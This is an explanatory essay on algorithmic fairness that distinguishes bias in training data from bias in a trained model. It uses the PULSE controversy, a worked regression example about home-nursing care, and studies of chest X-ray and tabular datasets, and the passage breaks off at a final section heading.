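# Bias in data and bias in a trained model: why studying one does not settle the other

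## What the two claims say

Machine learning is a way of making a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use such programs to help make decisions about people, and some of the programs treat groups of people differently. This is usually called algorithmic bias, but the term is loose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses it for problems at every stage, from framing the task to deploying the result. In particular, people tend to use the term without distinguishing the claim that the data used to make a program are biased from the claim that the program itself is biased.

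Suppose a model is trained to detect disease in medical scans. One person says that 20% of the training images are of women, and another says that the model misses more disease in women. The first claim describes the training images, and anyone with access to them can check it by counting, even if no model is ever trained on them. The second describes how the trained model behaves. Checking it requires running the model on a separate set of scans from women and men whose diagnoses doctors already know, but doesn't require access to the training images.

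In *Algorithmic bias*, a survey for philosophers, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) describe a developer who applies a learning procedure L to a dataset D to get a predictive model M, so that M = L(D). L includes the type of model, the quantity that training minimises, and settings such as how long training runs. They observe that people who discuss algorithmic bias nearly always mean bias in M.

The training data D are meant to represent a population, usually the people the model will be used on. After training, the developer tests M on evaluation data, which are examples not used in training, so a claim about the model depends on these data rather than on D. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of a loan-approval dataset of 1,000 people, with 600 used for training, 100 for choosing between versions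 of the model and 300 for the final test. Evaluation data can have faults of their own. If a test set contains very few women, a good overall score can hide many failures on women.

### Bias in a dataset

Data bias is a systematic mismatch between a dataset and what it is meant to represent. The mismatch can be in who the dataset includes or in what it records about them.

ImageNet is a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its makers meant it to cover natural images in general, but Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A dataset like this is unrepresentative, meaning that its group shares differ from those of the population it stands for. Whether a dataset is representative depends on the population as much as on the dataset. The same records may represent Boston well and Indianapolis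 badly, and a training set with 20% women is representative of a hospital where 20% of the patients are women.

Mismatches in what a dataset records matter most when they affect the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Label bias means that these outcomes are systematically wrong for one group. A medical dataset may use diagnosis as a stand-in for having the condition, so if doctors underdiagnose one group, some of its sick members are recorded as healthy. Suresh and Guttag use two invented stories to show why the distinction matters in practice. A researcher finds that her heart-attack detector misses more cases in women, adds records of women who had heart attacks, and sees the model improve. A colleague finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable and adds many more women to the data, but sees no change because his labels are ratings by human assessors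 and each new record adds another rating of the same kind.

A dataset can accurately record an unjust world. Fazelpour and Danks count this among the biases in data. Suresh and Guttag call it historical bias and note that it can arise even with perfect sampling and measurement. The mismatch definition is narrower and treats such a dataset as unbiased. That may seem too generous, but the definition lets us check a dataset against the world without first settling what the world ought to look like.

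"Representative" is also easy to confuse with "balanced". A balanced dataset has equal numbers from each group, either overall or within each label. In Suresh and Guttag's example, 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 might be pregnant. A perfectly representative sample would then be 5% pregnant, and they expect a model trained on it to be less robust for pregnant people because it has less data on them. Raising their share to half would balance the dataset but make it unrepresentative.

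Even careful writers conflate these two ideas. Gu and Oelke (2019), in *Understanding Bias in Machine Learning*, define biased data as data whose distribution differs from the population's. They then list "imbalance bias" and illustrate it with a made-up company that invites about 10% of applicants to interview, both in the training data and among today's applicants. By their definition, that training set has no bias in this respect. Yet the model fitted to it rejects too many people, and when they change the training data to an even split of invitations and rejections, the model's share of invitations comes close to the correct 10%. The imbalance here is between labels, not groups of people, but the example clearly shows that a dataset that matches the population can give a worse result than one that doesn't.

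### Bias in a model

Model bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups. There are at least three ways to measure it, and they can give different results for the same model. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, uses notation that helps distinguish them. Each person has features X, a group A and a true outcome Y, which is unknown at the time of the decision. The model computes a prediction Ŷ from the features.

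The error gap is the difference between groups in how often, or in which direction, the model is wrong. For missed disease it is

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = women) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = men),

the share of sick women whom the model passes as healthy, minus the same share for sick men. The remark that the model misses more disease in women is a claim about an error gap.

The output gap is the difference between groups in the average prediction or decision, whether or not it is accurate:

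E[Ŷ | A = women] − E[Ŷ | A = men].

Y does not appear in this formula, so an investigator can compute an output gap without knowing anyone's true outcome.

Group dependence is a change in the model's output when only the group signal in the input changes. To test for this, an investigator changes the recorded sex in a file or the name on a résumé, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the score changes. This test doesn't require true outcomes either, but the investigator must decide what "everything else" includes. Group dependence also differs from encoding. A model encodes a group difference when someone can read group membership from its internal state or outputs, even if the model doesn't use that information in a given decision.

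The word "signal" matters because a feature, or a combination of features, can be a proxy, meaning that it lets someone predict group membership. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives an example that involves no machine learning. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classrooms in alphabetical order and then fell behind in hiring teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The alphabetical rule produced an output gap between ethnic groups although ethnicity was not among its inputs. It also shows group dependence only if a surname counts as a group signal. There were no training data to repair, and Stinson points out that fixing the data would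 have meant changing the children's names.

A model can have an output gap without an error gap. Suppose a disease affects 12% of men and 8% of women, and a model flags exactly the people who have it. The model makes no errors, but its output gap is four percentage points. Fazelpour and Danks define bias as systematic deviation from some norm, and people who disagree about whether this model is biased are usually applying different norms. The model is unbiased if the norm is accuracy, and eliminating its output gap would mean missing sick men or flagging healthy women.

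That answer is harder to accept when injustice caused the real difference. In one of Fazelpour and Danks's examples, racism at a university lowers the success of minority students, and a model trained on the university's records predicts lower success for them. If the university uses these predictions for admissions, it passes the harm on to new applicants. But if it uses them to decide who gets extra support, the same gap in predictions leads it to give minority students more help. So the numbers alone are not enough to decide whether to call the gap bias.

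Someone who says that a model has no error gap should also say which error they counted. Fazelpour and Danks report a mathematical result that if a model makes mistakes and the true outcome is more common in some groups than in others, the model cannot have the same error rates in each group and also be right equally often in each group when it makes a given prediction.

Neither claim is about estimator bias or inductive bias, which are two technical senses of the word. Estimator bias is the difference between the expected value of a statistical estimate and the true value of the quantity. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learning procedure generalise beyond its examples, and every learning procedure needs some.

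With one measure of model bias fixed, the two claims combine in four ways.

| | Model shows no gap | Model shows a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset matches what it stands for | Neither claim is true | Only the claim about the model is true |
| Dataset does not match | Only the claim about the data is true | Both are true, and whether one explains the other is a further question |

Changing the measure can move a model from one column to the other while its training data stay the same. A small constructed case comes first, followed by real cases ranging from medical imaging to hiring.

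### The dispute over data as the source

Many people would expect the two mixed cells of the table to be nearly empty, because they think models are biased when, and because, their data are. The first thing Gu and Oelke tell newcomers to keep in mind is that bias gets into a model through the data used to build it. The best-known dispute over this idea took place on Twitter in June 2020 and concerned a program named PULSE.

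*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) turns blurred pictures of faces into sharp ones. It uses StyleGAN, an existing image generator whose developers had trained it on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of face photographs. PULSE searches the faces StyleGAN can produce for one that matches the blurred input when shrunk. Many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, so the result is a plausible face rather than a recovery of the original. PULSE turned a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man's face, which a Twitter user posted on 20 June.

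The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the tweets that followed. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the system had been trained on photographs of mainly white people, and that if someone trained the same system on a dataset from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed him to a tutorial she had recently given. According to VentureBeat, which openly took her side, the tutorial's message was that fairness concerns society as well as datasets and mathematics.

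LeCun answered that he would have written "only when" if he had meant that data were the sole cause. He listed five sources of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and how people deploy the system. But he maintained that the bias in PULSE came from the data. He also thought data had become the primary source of bias generally, since deep learning works from raw inputs and no longer needs hand-designed features. He wrote that the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears during training. One researcher replied that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice. Another objected that some systems are biased regardless of the data, and that others show bias amplification, a stronger link between group and label in a model's outputs than in its training data.

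Part of the dispute was about the logic of one sentence in LeCun's tweet. Read literally, it means that biased data are sufficient to make a model biased, but his critics took it to mean that biased data are necessary. In the table, the first claim rules out an unbiased model trained on biased data, and the second rules out a biased model trained on unbiased data. The literal reading also has a problem, since Gu and Oelke concede that a model does not necessarily pick up every bias in its data.

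The Senegal thought experiment holds L fixed and varies D. If LeCun was right about the outcome, D matters a great deal, but we can't infer what would happen if D were fixed and L varied. He also describes the photographs as *mainly* showing white people and the system as making *everyone* look white. If we take this literally, a count of the photographs does not explain the step from most to all.

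Menon and colleagues added a section to their paper that tested several possible sources of the bias in PULSE itself. They varied the region of StyleGAN's output space that PULSE searches, and they restarted the search from many random points in case it was overlooking suitable faces. Neither change seemed to matter. On 100 photographs per group from a more diverse dataset, PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of Black subjects and 83.4% of white subjects, with the highest rate, 90.2%, for Latino subjects. They judged that this variation was not the main cause. The remaining candidate was StyleGAN, and they cited an analysis by other researchers in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white and 10.1% were Black.

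This clears most of PULSE's search procedure, but it does not show that the data is responsible, because StyleGAN is itself a trained model. Menon and colleagues note that generators of this type do not necessarily cover the whole range of their training images, and that this may worsen a bias in the dataset. A later experiment supports LeCun more directly. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) tested PULSE with a generator trained on a balanced set of animal pictures, half of them cats. PULSE appeared to meet all three of the paper's fairness criteria except when the input was a single pixel, and a rival method using the same generator appeared to meet them even then. On this evidence, the make-up of the training images probably explains much of what happened to Obama's picture, though the choice of method still made a difference for single-pixel inputs.

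Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, gave the fullest reply to the general view in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). She first considers the proposed remedy of repairing the dataset by resampling or reweighting it. To do this, a developer must know in advance which features cause the trouble and have complete labels for the protected groups and every proxy, which is rarely feasible with large collections of images or text. Some imbalance therefore remains, and its effect on the model depends on the model's design.

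Hooker points out that nobody in the field doubts that design choices affect a model's accuracy, so it would be strange if they had no effect on how errors fall across groups. Her examples concern rare features. Models tend to learn these late in training, so they are the first to be lost when a developer stops early. Compressing a model to save memory, or adding noise to protect privacy, reduces accuracy most for the groups with the fewest examples. She does not tell anyone to ignore the data, but she also worries that the slogan lets people who design models treat bias as somebody else's responsibility.

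Hooker's examples show that D does not fix the size of a gap. They are weaker evidence that L can produce one on its own, because in nearly all of them the design choice enlarges a difference that comes from a group having few examples. Stinson describes a clearer case from Ghadiri and colleagues, using k-means, a standard method for sorting points into k clusters. It places k centres so as to keep the total distance from points to centres small. If the data contains a large, spread-out group and a small group far away, and k is two, the method can put both centres inside the large group. Every member of the small group is then far from any centre, even though no point is missing or wrong. When Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective but not the data, each group got a centre.

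Someone who shares LeCun's view could answer that the small group's size caused the problem, and that size is a fact about the data. This reply has some force, but it changes the meaning of "biased data" from data that misrepresent a population to data that are merely unbalanced. If only misrepresentation counts as bias, k-means is a counterexample to the slogan. Counting imbalance too would make nearly every real dataset biased, and the slogan would then be hard to refute.

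Either way, LeCun and Hooker still disagree about what to do in practice. LeCun would equalise the categories during training, but Hooker thinks developers often cannot, because they do not have labels identifying which group each example belongs to.

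## A worked example with two groups and two models

A small invented example produces all four combinations in the table above, using numbers that are easy to check by hand. A home-nursing service wants to predict how many days of care a patient needs, y, from a severity score, x, that runs from 2 to 6. Half of its patients are in group A and half are in group B. Scores have the same distribution in both groups, so a patient's group can't be inferred from their score.

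The service fits a straight line to its past records by least squares, a standard method that picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. It does this in two ways. Model 1 uses only the score:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x.

Model 2 adds a group variable g, which is 0 for patients in A and 1 for patients in B:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x + b₂g.

Both models receive records with a group column, but Model 1 ignores it. Any difference between the models therefore comes from the learning procedure and not from the dataset. The service trains each model once on data in which 50% of patients are in B and once on data in which 10% are. Half of the real patients are in B, so the 10% dataset is unrepresentative. Error is the prediction minus the true number of days, so a negative error means the model predicts too few days.

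### When the groups do not differ

Suppose first that everyone needs 2x days and the records are correct. Every record lies on the line y = 2x, and both models fit that line exactly, with Model 2 giving its group variable a coefficient of zero. Every prediction is correct whether B makes up 50% of the data or 10%, so neither model has any gap even when the dataset is unrepresentative.

Real records are noisier than this. Suppose patients' needs scatter around 2x with a standard deviation of 2 days, and the service has 100 records. Model 2 has to estimate B's level from B's records alone. At the average score, its typical error for a group with n records is 2/√n. With 50 patients from each group, the error is 0.28 days for both. With 10 patients from B and 90 from A, it is 0.63 days for B and 0.21 days for A.

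So under-representation makes the predictions for B somewhat less precise, but they are as likely to be too high as too low. The size of the error depends on the number of B's records, not their share of the data. With 1,000 patients from B, it would be about 0.06 days, even if they were still only 10% of the data. Model 1 fits one line to all the records, so its chance error is the same for both groups.

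More data would not help if the scores were noisy and the groups had different averages. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, assume unlimited data, correct outcomes and the same amount of noise in everyone's features. In their example the true relation is y = x for everyone, but one group averages 1 and the other 4. The noise flattens the fitted line to a slope of 8/11, so on average the model predicts about 0.27 too much for the low group and 0.55 too little for the high group. The clean result for the nursing service holds only if the scores are exact or the groups have the same spread.

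### When the groups really differ

Now suppose that patients in A need 2x days, patients in B need 2x + 4, and the records are still correct. Model 1 has to give the same prediction to everyone with the same score. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their outcomes. If p is B's share of the data, that average is

(1 − p) · 2x + p · (2x + 4) = 2x + 4p.

These averages lie on a straight line, so that line is Model 1. Its intercept is 4p, where p is B's share of the data, so it predicts 4p days too many for A and 4 − 4p days too few for B. When B makes up half of the data, the model predicts 2 days too many for A and 2 too few for B. When B makes up 10%, it predicts 0.4 days too many for A and 3.6 too few for B. Model 2 gives each group its own intercept and makes no errors at either share.

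Balancing the data does not shrink the gap between the two groups' errors in Model 1. The errors differ by four days at any share, because the model treats the groups alike and their needs differ by four days. The share only determines how the error is divided. At 50% the errors are the same size but in opposite directions, so an auditor who compared only their sizes would find no gap. The overall score can also mislead. If the service tests each version of Model 1 on data with the same mix as its training data, the average squared error is 4 at 50% and 1.44 at 10%, so someone who looked only at this score would choose the 10% version, which is worse for B.

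The derivation relies on the equal spread of scores. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the general result. If the true rule is y = b₀ + b₁x + βs and the developer leaves out the group variable s, least squares gives

slope = b₁ + Δ, intercept = b₀ + βs̄ − Δx̄, where Δ = β · Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

and the bars mark averages. For the nursing service the covariance of score and group is zero, so Δ disappears and only βs̄, four times B's share, is left. In Žliobaitė's own example it isn't zero. An invented society pays 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants, who also have less education on average. Fitted without the immigrant variable, the model recommends 602 plus 128 for each year. Education has become a partial proxy: the groups' average recommendations differ by about 333, although the difference in schooling accounts for only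 260.

Educational testing researchers have worried about errors like Model 1's since the 1960s. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, credit T. Anne Cleary with the first quantitative definition of test bias. Under her definition, a test is biased if a regression line shared by all groups consistently makes predictions that are too high or too low for members of one group, and it is biased against that group if the predictions are too low. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three schools and found little sign of bias, but later and larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

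Model 2 passes Cleary's test, but it has an output gap of four days, and changing the group recorded in a patient's file changes its prediction by four days. Model 1 shows neither effect but fails Cleary's test, so whether each model counts as biased depends on the measure. Khani and Liang prove a similar result for linear regression with noisy features, where adding the group variable shrinks the error gap but makes the model treat otherwise identical people differently. Using the group variable may seem unobjectionable when it gives patients four extra days they need, but it could be legally risky in other settings. As Fazelpour and Danks point out, US courts often apply strict scrutiny to explicit use of attributes such as race.

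### When one group's records are wrong

The last case is label bias. Everyone needs 2x days again, but the service recorded the days patients received, and patients in B received four fewer than they needed. The same derivation with −4 in place of +4 gives Model 1 as ŷ = 2x − 4p. It predicts two days too few for everyone when B makes up half of the data, and 0.4 too few when B makes up 10%. The model is inaccurate, but it has no gap, because B's faulty records lower the predictions for A just as much. The unrepresentative dataset, with 10% from B, is better here even for patients in B, because it contains fewer faulty records.

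Model 2 learns each group's records separately. It is exactly right for A and four days short for B at either share.

| True need and records | B's share of data | Model 1 error, A | Model 1 error, B | Model 2 error, A | Model 2 error, B | Model 2 output gap, B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same need, correct records | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same need, correct records | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
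| B needs 4 more, correct records | 50% | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| B needs 4 more, correct records | 10% | +0.4 | −3.6 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Same need, B's records 4 too low | 50% | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Same need, B's records 4 too low | 10% | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Model 1 has no output gap in any row, because the two groups have the same scores.

The service would have trouble discovering any of this from its own files. If it holds out some of the faulty records for evaluation, Model 2 looks perfect. Model 1, trained on the 50% dataset, seems to give A two days too few and B two days too many, an apparent gap of four days where none exists. Thorndike, another testing researcher, raised this difficulty in the 1970s. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, he objected that the discussion of fairness had assumed the recorded outcome was a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure".

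*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves a theorem that covers this case. The theorem compares two models that predict a faulty record, one of which uses an extra variable. Suppose that among people who are alike in every other variable, the fuller model's predictions have zero or negative covariance with the truth. Then the simpler model is at least as accurate about the truth, and strictly more accurate if the extra variable changes any predictions. In our example, patients with the same score all have the same true need, so the covariance is zero. At 50%, Model 1's average squared error is 4 against both the truth and the records, while Model 2's is 8 against the truth and 0 against the records. The paper also proves that the extra variable does no harm when the records differ from the truth only by independent random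 noise. Here it makes Model 2 less accurate about the truth because the errors in the records depend on the patient's group.

Leaving out the group variable protects B only because the score reveals nothing about group. If the files also held addresses that revealed group, a model without the group variable could behave much like Model 2. This fits the results on real datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025). Under-representation mostly changed little, and label bias did the most harm when other features revealed the group.

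### Why the training data cannot decide the matter alone

An auditor examining the service's dataset would find that B's records are four days lower than A's at every score. Patients in B may need less care, or they may need the same care and have received less. The records and the two models fitted to them would be the same in either case. If the difference in need is real, Model 2 is exact and Model 1's errors differ by four days between the groups. If the records understate B's need, Model 1 has no error gap and Model 2 predicts too few days of care for B. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the dataset and the models' code which model has the error gap.

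*On the (im)possibility of fairness*, by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), names the two assumptions an auditor might make. "What you see is what you get" means the records essentially match the truth. "We're all equal" means the groups do not truly differ, whatever the records show. Friedler and colleagues argue that any guarantee of fairness depends on an assumption about how records relate to the truth. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) adds that people must make such an assumption because they usually cannot measure the true outcome.

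Because M = L(D), an error gap depends on the learning procedure L, the dataset D and the true relation between features and outcomes. Changing any one of these while holding the other two fixed can create or remove a gap. The auditor's problem comes from varying the true relation. Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 when B really needs more care shows the effect of L. The effect of D appears when faulty records replace correct ones, with Model 2 and equal needs held fixed.

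All four cells of the earlier table now have an example, with error gap as the measure:

- Neither claim is true when needs are equal, the records are correct and B makes up half of the data.
- Only the claim about the data is true when B's share of those same records drops to 10%. It is also the only true claim for Model 1 with faulty records.
- Only the claim about the model is true for Model 1 when B really needs more care and makes up half of the data.
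- Both are true for Model 2 with faulty records.

In the third example, the variable that Model 1 needs is in the dataset, and Model 2 uses it. Leaving it out of Model 1 was therefore a decision about the model, not a flaw in the data.

### Evidence and proof

An invented example can prove that neither claim implies the other, since one exception refutes a rule, but it can't show how common exceptions are. Fazelpour and Danks expect them to be uncommon in one direction. They say a model will "typically" reflect biases in its data, because nearly all learning algorithms produce models that partly mirror the data's statistics. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that this doesn't always happen, even when the people whose decisions produced the data discriminated.

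Data bias is therefore evidence about a model. Suppose 60 of every 100 models trained on data with label bias have an error gap, compared with 20 of every 100 trained on accurate records. Someone who knows only that a model's training data has label bias should then think a gap more likely than not, but if they announced a gap every time, they would be wrong 40 times in 100. To find out whether a particular model has a gap, they would have to test it against outcomes they trust, or know enough about the learning procedure and the truth to calculate the answer, as in the nursing example.

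The same is true of inference from a model back to its data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's expected error gap into three parts. The first comes from differences in how predictable the groups' outcomes are, and shrinks only if someone measures new variables. The second comes from chance in which examples the training set contains, like B's 0.63 days above, and shrinks with more examples. The third comes from using a type of model too rigid to fit both groups, as Model 1 is when their needs differ. Collecting more records in the same proportions would not change Model 1's errors.

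A gap between the groups' errors is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem with the data when it appears in Model 2 than in Model 1. Because Model 2 has a separate intercept for each group, least squares makes its average error on each group's training records zero. If its predictions for B are still four days short on average when tested against trustworthy outcomes, and it had plenty of training records, then B's training records almost certainly do not match the patients it is being used on. Model 1 can produce a four-day difference between the groups' errors even when every record is correct.

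## Removing a group from the training data

In the nursing example, cutting B's share of the records from 50% to 10% created no error gap as long as the records were correct and both groups had the same needs. Ceccon and colleagues made more severe changes to real datasets. In some runs, they deleted part or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In others, they kept the group but falsified its outcomes.

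Five of the seven datasets are tables of records. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and models use it to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other four cover reoffending (Compas), violent crime rates in US communities (Crime), employment (Folktables) and credit risk (German). The two medical datasets are NIH (chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions) and Fitzpatrick17k (photographs of skin conditions). Adult appears in two comparisons, one by gender and one by marital status, so there are eight comparisons in all.

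For each comparison, the researchers removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from both the training data and the validation data, the separate examples developers use to choose a model's settings. They trained models without any fairness correction and without group membership as an input, and tested them on a random sample of the original dataset that still included the group. They repeated each run ten times.

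Their main measure, equal opportunity, is one kind of error gap:

EO = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = advantaged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = disadvantaged).

Each term is a true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model identifies. A positive is a desirable outcome in the tabular datasets, such as being a good credit risk, and a medical condition in the other two datasets. For the X-rays, EO equals the gap in missed disease defined at the beginning, because a model that finds 44% of sick women misses the other 56%.

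The table gives the average EO for logistic regression on the tabular datasets and for neural networks on the images. The last column shows how well a separate model could predict a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Groups compared | EO, original data | EO, group removed | EO, all the group's positives relabelled negative | Proxy strength |
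|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult | Married, unmarried | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas | White, Black | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime | White, other | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables | White, other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German | Over 25, 25 and under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH | Men, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
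| Fitzpatrick17k | Light skin, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the group made a statistically significant difference in three of the eight comparisons, two in Adult and one in NIH. When trained without any women, the Adult model found 41% of high-earning women instead of 53%, while its rate for men stayed about the same. Removing 80% of the women had left the gap at 0.09, so it seems to have mattered whether the training data included any women at all. One possible reason, which Ceccon and colleagues did not test, is that Adult has a field that distinguishes husbands from wives, so a model trained only on men learns almost nothing about what "wife" implies for income.

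Removing unmarried people from the training data raised the share of high earners the model found among them from 29% to 37%. In the original data, only 7% of unmarried people earned more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained on both groups can therefore learn to treat signs of being unmarried as evidence of a low income, which a model trained only on married people can't do. This is probably why the less representative dataset gave the smaller error gap.

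The other five comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. In German, the gap on the original data was 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.13 across the ten runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result also depends on the measure. Removing people with dark skin from Fitzpatrick17k did not significantly change EO, and it narrowed the output gap from 0.15 to 0.09. But it moved the difference in balanced accuracy (the average of the rates of correct answers for positives and negatives) from −0.01 to 0.03, to the disadvantage of dark-skinned people.

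### Faulty labels and proxies

Ceccon and colleagues created label bias by relabelling some of the disadvantaged group's positives in the training data as negatives. On Adult, relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as removing every woman had. On NIH, when they relabelled every sick woman as healthy, the model identified 3% of the sick women and 52% of the sick men in the test data.

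The damage depended heavily on proxies. An X-ray almost always reveals the patient's sex, so the NIH figure in the last column rounds to 1.00. A model trained on the false labels can therefore learn one rule for women and another for men, much as Model 2 did with its group column. In Folktables and Compas, the features predict race much less accurately, so the model cannot apply what it learns from the false labels to only one group. On Compas, where a positive is a defendant who does not reoffend, relabelling all the Black positives as negatives cut the true positive rate for Black defendants from 68% to 7%, but it also cut the rate for white defendants from 85% to 22%, leaving the gap slightly smaller than before. With a support vector classifier, both rates fell to zero because the model predicted that practically everyone would reoffend, so there was no gap in EO.

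These datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies, so comparing them proves little about the cause. Ceccon and colleagues therefore also removed features from Adult and Folktables one at a time, starting with the one most closely related to the group. As the proxies weakened, the same amount of relabelling widened the gap less. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar pattern in medical images. Researchers mislabelled 25% of one group's positives as negative and tested the models on clean data. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a model's ability to detect the group was below 0.9 on the same scale. Above that, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the easier it was to detect.

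Adding people to a dataset can therefore harm them. If clinics often miss a disease in women, any model that can recognise women will learn the mistake more thoroughly from more of those clinics' records. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that even when a fifth of the positives are mislabelled, it may be better to leave the group out. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. The sixth comparison was for marital status, where leaving the group out had helped even with the original labels. The results support checking labels before collecting more records, but they only weakly support excluding anyone. Ceccon and colleagues also warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion.

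The test sets are unbiased only in a narrow sense. Each is a random sample of the original dataset, without the faults added for the experiments, so any fault already in the dataset remains. The NIH labels, for example, come from software that read radiologists' reports, so a mistake by the software or the radiologist counts as the truth in the test. If a dataset used health costs to stand for illness, a random sample of it would too. The experiments can therefore measure how an added fault affects a model, but not how well the model treats groups when judged against the real outcomes. They also cover only three kinds of data bias and compare two groups at a time.

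### A conflicting result from chest X-rays

The best-known evidence that a missing group does matter comes from the same X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models on sets of NIH images in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were of women. They used DenseNet-121, as Ceccon and colleagues later did. Every training set had 48,568 images, and they matched the male and female images for the number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and confirmed the pattern with two other networks and a second collection, CheXpert.

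Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women than models trained only on women, and the same was true with the sexes reversed. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, average performance on that sex across all the diseases was still significantly worse than with a balanced training set. Models trained on a balanced set performed about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex.

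The results of the two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Ceccon and colleagues also found that removing all women from the training data lowered the share of women's disease that the model detected, from 44% to 39%. The results conflict mainly on partial imbalance. When Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women, leaving a training set that was about 15% female, EO was 0.03, not significantly different from its starting value. Larrazabal and colleagues had found a significant loss with a training set that was 25% female.

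Some of this difference may come from what each team compared. Larrazabal and colleagues compared women's results across training sets. EO compares women with men under the same training set, so a change that hurts both sexes changes EO less. Larrazabal and colleagues also replaced each missing woman with a man, whereas Ceccon and colleagues deleted women and let the dataset shrink. This probably explains little, since the extra men should, if anything, have improved the model's results on women's X-rays too.

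The difference in measures is a more plausible explanation. Larrazabal and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. A true positive rate also depends on the cut-off above which the model reports disease. Suppose a model scores every sick man 0.7, every healthy man 0.3, every sick woman 0.45 and every healthy woman 0.05. It ranks patients perfectly within each sex, so both AUCs are 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, it finds all the sick men and none of the sick women. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes such group differences to using the same cut-off for every group.

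AUC uses the scores of all patients, while a true positive rate uses only the sick ones and counts only which side of the cut-off they fall on. A small loss in performance will therefore often show up in AUC but be hidden by noise in the true positive rate. An average over twenty repetitions is also more precise than one over ten. However, a highly statistically significant loss can still be small, so both sets of results could be consistent with a modest effect.

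The NIH dataset contains 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, and images of the same patient resemble each other. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* cites earlier work showing that statistical tests produce too many false positives when they ignore this similarity. Ceccon and colleagues kept one image per patient. Larrazabal and colleagues used more images than the dataset has patients, so their tests may somewhat overstate the significance of their results.

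The choice of cut-off can matter more than the training data. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to tell dense from less dense breast tissue in mammograms. They defined groups by make of scanner, which a model could identify perfectly. Hologic machines produced 89% of the images. In one experiment, they relabelled 30% of the Hologic patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense. They then set the cut-off so that 10% of the non-dense images in the validation data would count as dense.

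When the validation labels were correct, the model found 89.8% of the dense Hologic images in the test set, close to the 91.5% found by a model trained on clean labels. When the validation labels had the same faults as the training labels, it found 51.8%, because the faulty labels moved the cut-off. The rates for the other two makes fell by only about ten percentage points, so a slight disadvantage for Hologic images became a large one. Two hospitals could therefore use models fitted to identical training data and get very different error gaps, because one had better labels for choosing the cut-off.

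### When a group's share matters

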